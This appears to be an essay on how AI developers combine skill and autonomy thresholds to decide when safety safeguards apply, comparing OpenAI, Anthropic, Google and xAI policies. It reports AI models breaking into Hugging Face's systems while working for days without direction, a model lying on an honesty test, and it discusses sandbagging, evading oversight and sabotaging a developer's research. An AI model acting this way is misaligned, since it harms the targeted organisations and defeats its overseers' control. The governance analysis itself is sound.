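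No model gets the safeguards if the developer assumes autonomy is absent, but every model with a skill of at least 80% gets them if the developer assumes it is present. To lower the skill threshold, the developer estimates the greatest autonomy a current model could plausibly have. If that is three attempts per step, a model with a skill of about 68% has an even chance of completing the attack, so the safeguards apply from that skill level up. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that attempts are independent.

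| Skill per attempt | Attempts per step | Chance of completing the attack | Safeguards if autonomy is assumed absent | Safeguards if autonomy is assumed present | Safeguards with the lower skill threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 12% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 3 | 98% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 1 | 0.1% | No | No | Yes |
| 70% | 3 | 58% | No | No | Yes |

Assuming that models lack autonomy leaves both dangerous models without safeguards. Assuming that they have it covers the more skilled one but misses the other, which makes up for its weaker skill by trying again. The lower threshold covers both, but also applies to two models that are unlikely to complete the attack.

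The lower threshold therefore makes most sense when autonomy can make up for weak skill. If the attack required a minimum level of skill that no number of attempts could replace, it would be enough to keep the original threshold and assume that autonomy is present, as long as that threshold was no higher than the minimum.

The right choice also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. A developer loses little by monitoring a model that turns out to be harmless. Halting the model's development is a much greater burden, so the developer might reasonably want some evidence that the capability is present first. Assuming that a capability is absent is hardest to defend when the safeguard would be easy to adopt and the possible harm is severe.

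OpenAI already takes the cautious approach in other cases. If a model may be sandbagging, the framework allows OpenAI to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cites the company's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule out that it is. Applying that practice to long-range autonomy would have required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

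### Combinations in other rules

Capability thresholds are common in AI companies' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison METR has updated since 2024, counted twelve companies with published policies. All the policies in its original version used capability thresholds, but developers differ in how they combine them.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. For loss of control, it describes three tiers that combine several abilities:

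| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to deceive or avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on tasks with several steps, but below human experts | Basic situational awareness when prompted, and deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection across a variety of tests |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Situational awareness and stealth good enough that monitoring can't reliably detect it or rule it out |

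OpenAI does not specify which tier a model belongs in if its working ability matches Tier 3 but its ability to deceive matches only Tier 1. If a model has to match a tier's whole description, this one would stay in Tier 1, and a test that underestimates its ability to deceive could keep a very capable model there. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and attaches no particular safeguards to them. It decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

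Two other commitments in the document would make a joint rule safer. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. For models that the EU's AI Act covers, it also updates its risk report if further training or new connections to its systems materially change the risk. A developer that relies on a model's lack of autonomy could list greater autonomy as one of these conditions, and reconsider its decision if the model later gained better memory or scaffolding.

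Anthropic's approach depends less on a single trigger. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, and in its August risk report it weighs eight claims about misalignment together. This lets Anthropic consider how capabilities, propensities and safeguards interact, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken a rule. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, much vaguer document to comply with SB 53, which leaves its more detailed commitments without legal force.

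Under Google's rule, an updated model needs new safety tests if it either has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Even so, the Midas Project questioned whether Google had followed this rule in February 2026. An update to Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its tests of the older model still applied, and later said it had run more. A rule that either condition can trigger is harder to avoid than one that requires both, but people can still disagree about whether either condition has been met.

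A rule about a single measurement can fail in a similar way. Gallagher reports that xAI's policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. In effect, xAI had added a second condition after the fact. Critics accused OpenAI of doing the same.

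### One threshold for the whole task

A developer can set a single threshold for a task that requires both capabilities, rather than measuring each one separately. OpenAI does this with its Critical level for cyber capability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Both criteria include autonomy, so a model that can do either of these things meets the threshold even if a separate autonomy test is in doubt.

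The threshold is still open to dispute. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such models until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but pointed out that the flaws the models had exploited might not cover "all severity levels".

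In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated a model as Critical for the first time. A threshold based on a whole task can give a clear answer once a model has shown it can do the task, but by then the model is already dangerous. Developers therefore also need an earlier warning level, which separate measurements of skill and autonomy could provide.

### Changes after the Hugging Face incident

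The July incident also revived the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The models involved reportedly worked for days without human direction. Johnston told Nolan the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the Critical level and said it was conducting a review.

The incident shows how quickly the assumption that a capability is absent can become outdated. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough in February, because the models involved were newer and more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another reason for concern, which OpenAI found at about the same time. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and developed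 new tests based on the failures.

In August, OpenAI began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version will keep the joint condition.

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor their models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

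This definition is another joint condition. Read literally, it would exclude a model that broke into another company and deleted files without exposing them, or one that sabotaged its own developer's research. Misalignment safeguards for internal use were meant to prevent that kind of sabotage, among other dangers.

OpenAI's later practice relies less on measuring autonomy. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it monitors all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Tool use is an affordance, and OpenAI can check for it much more easily than for long-range autonomy. The monitoring rule will cover some models that pose little danger, but it applies even when OpenAI is unsure how autonomous a model is.
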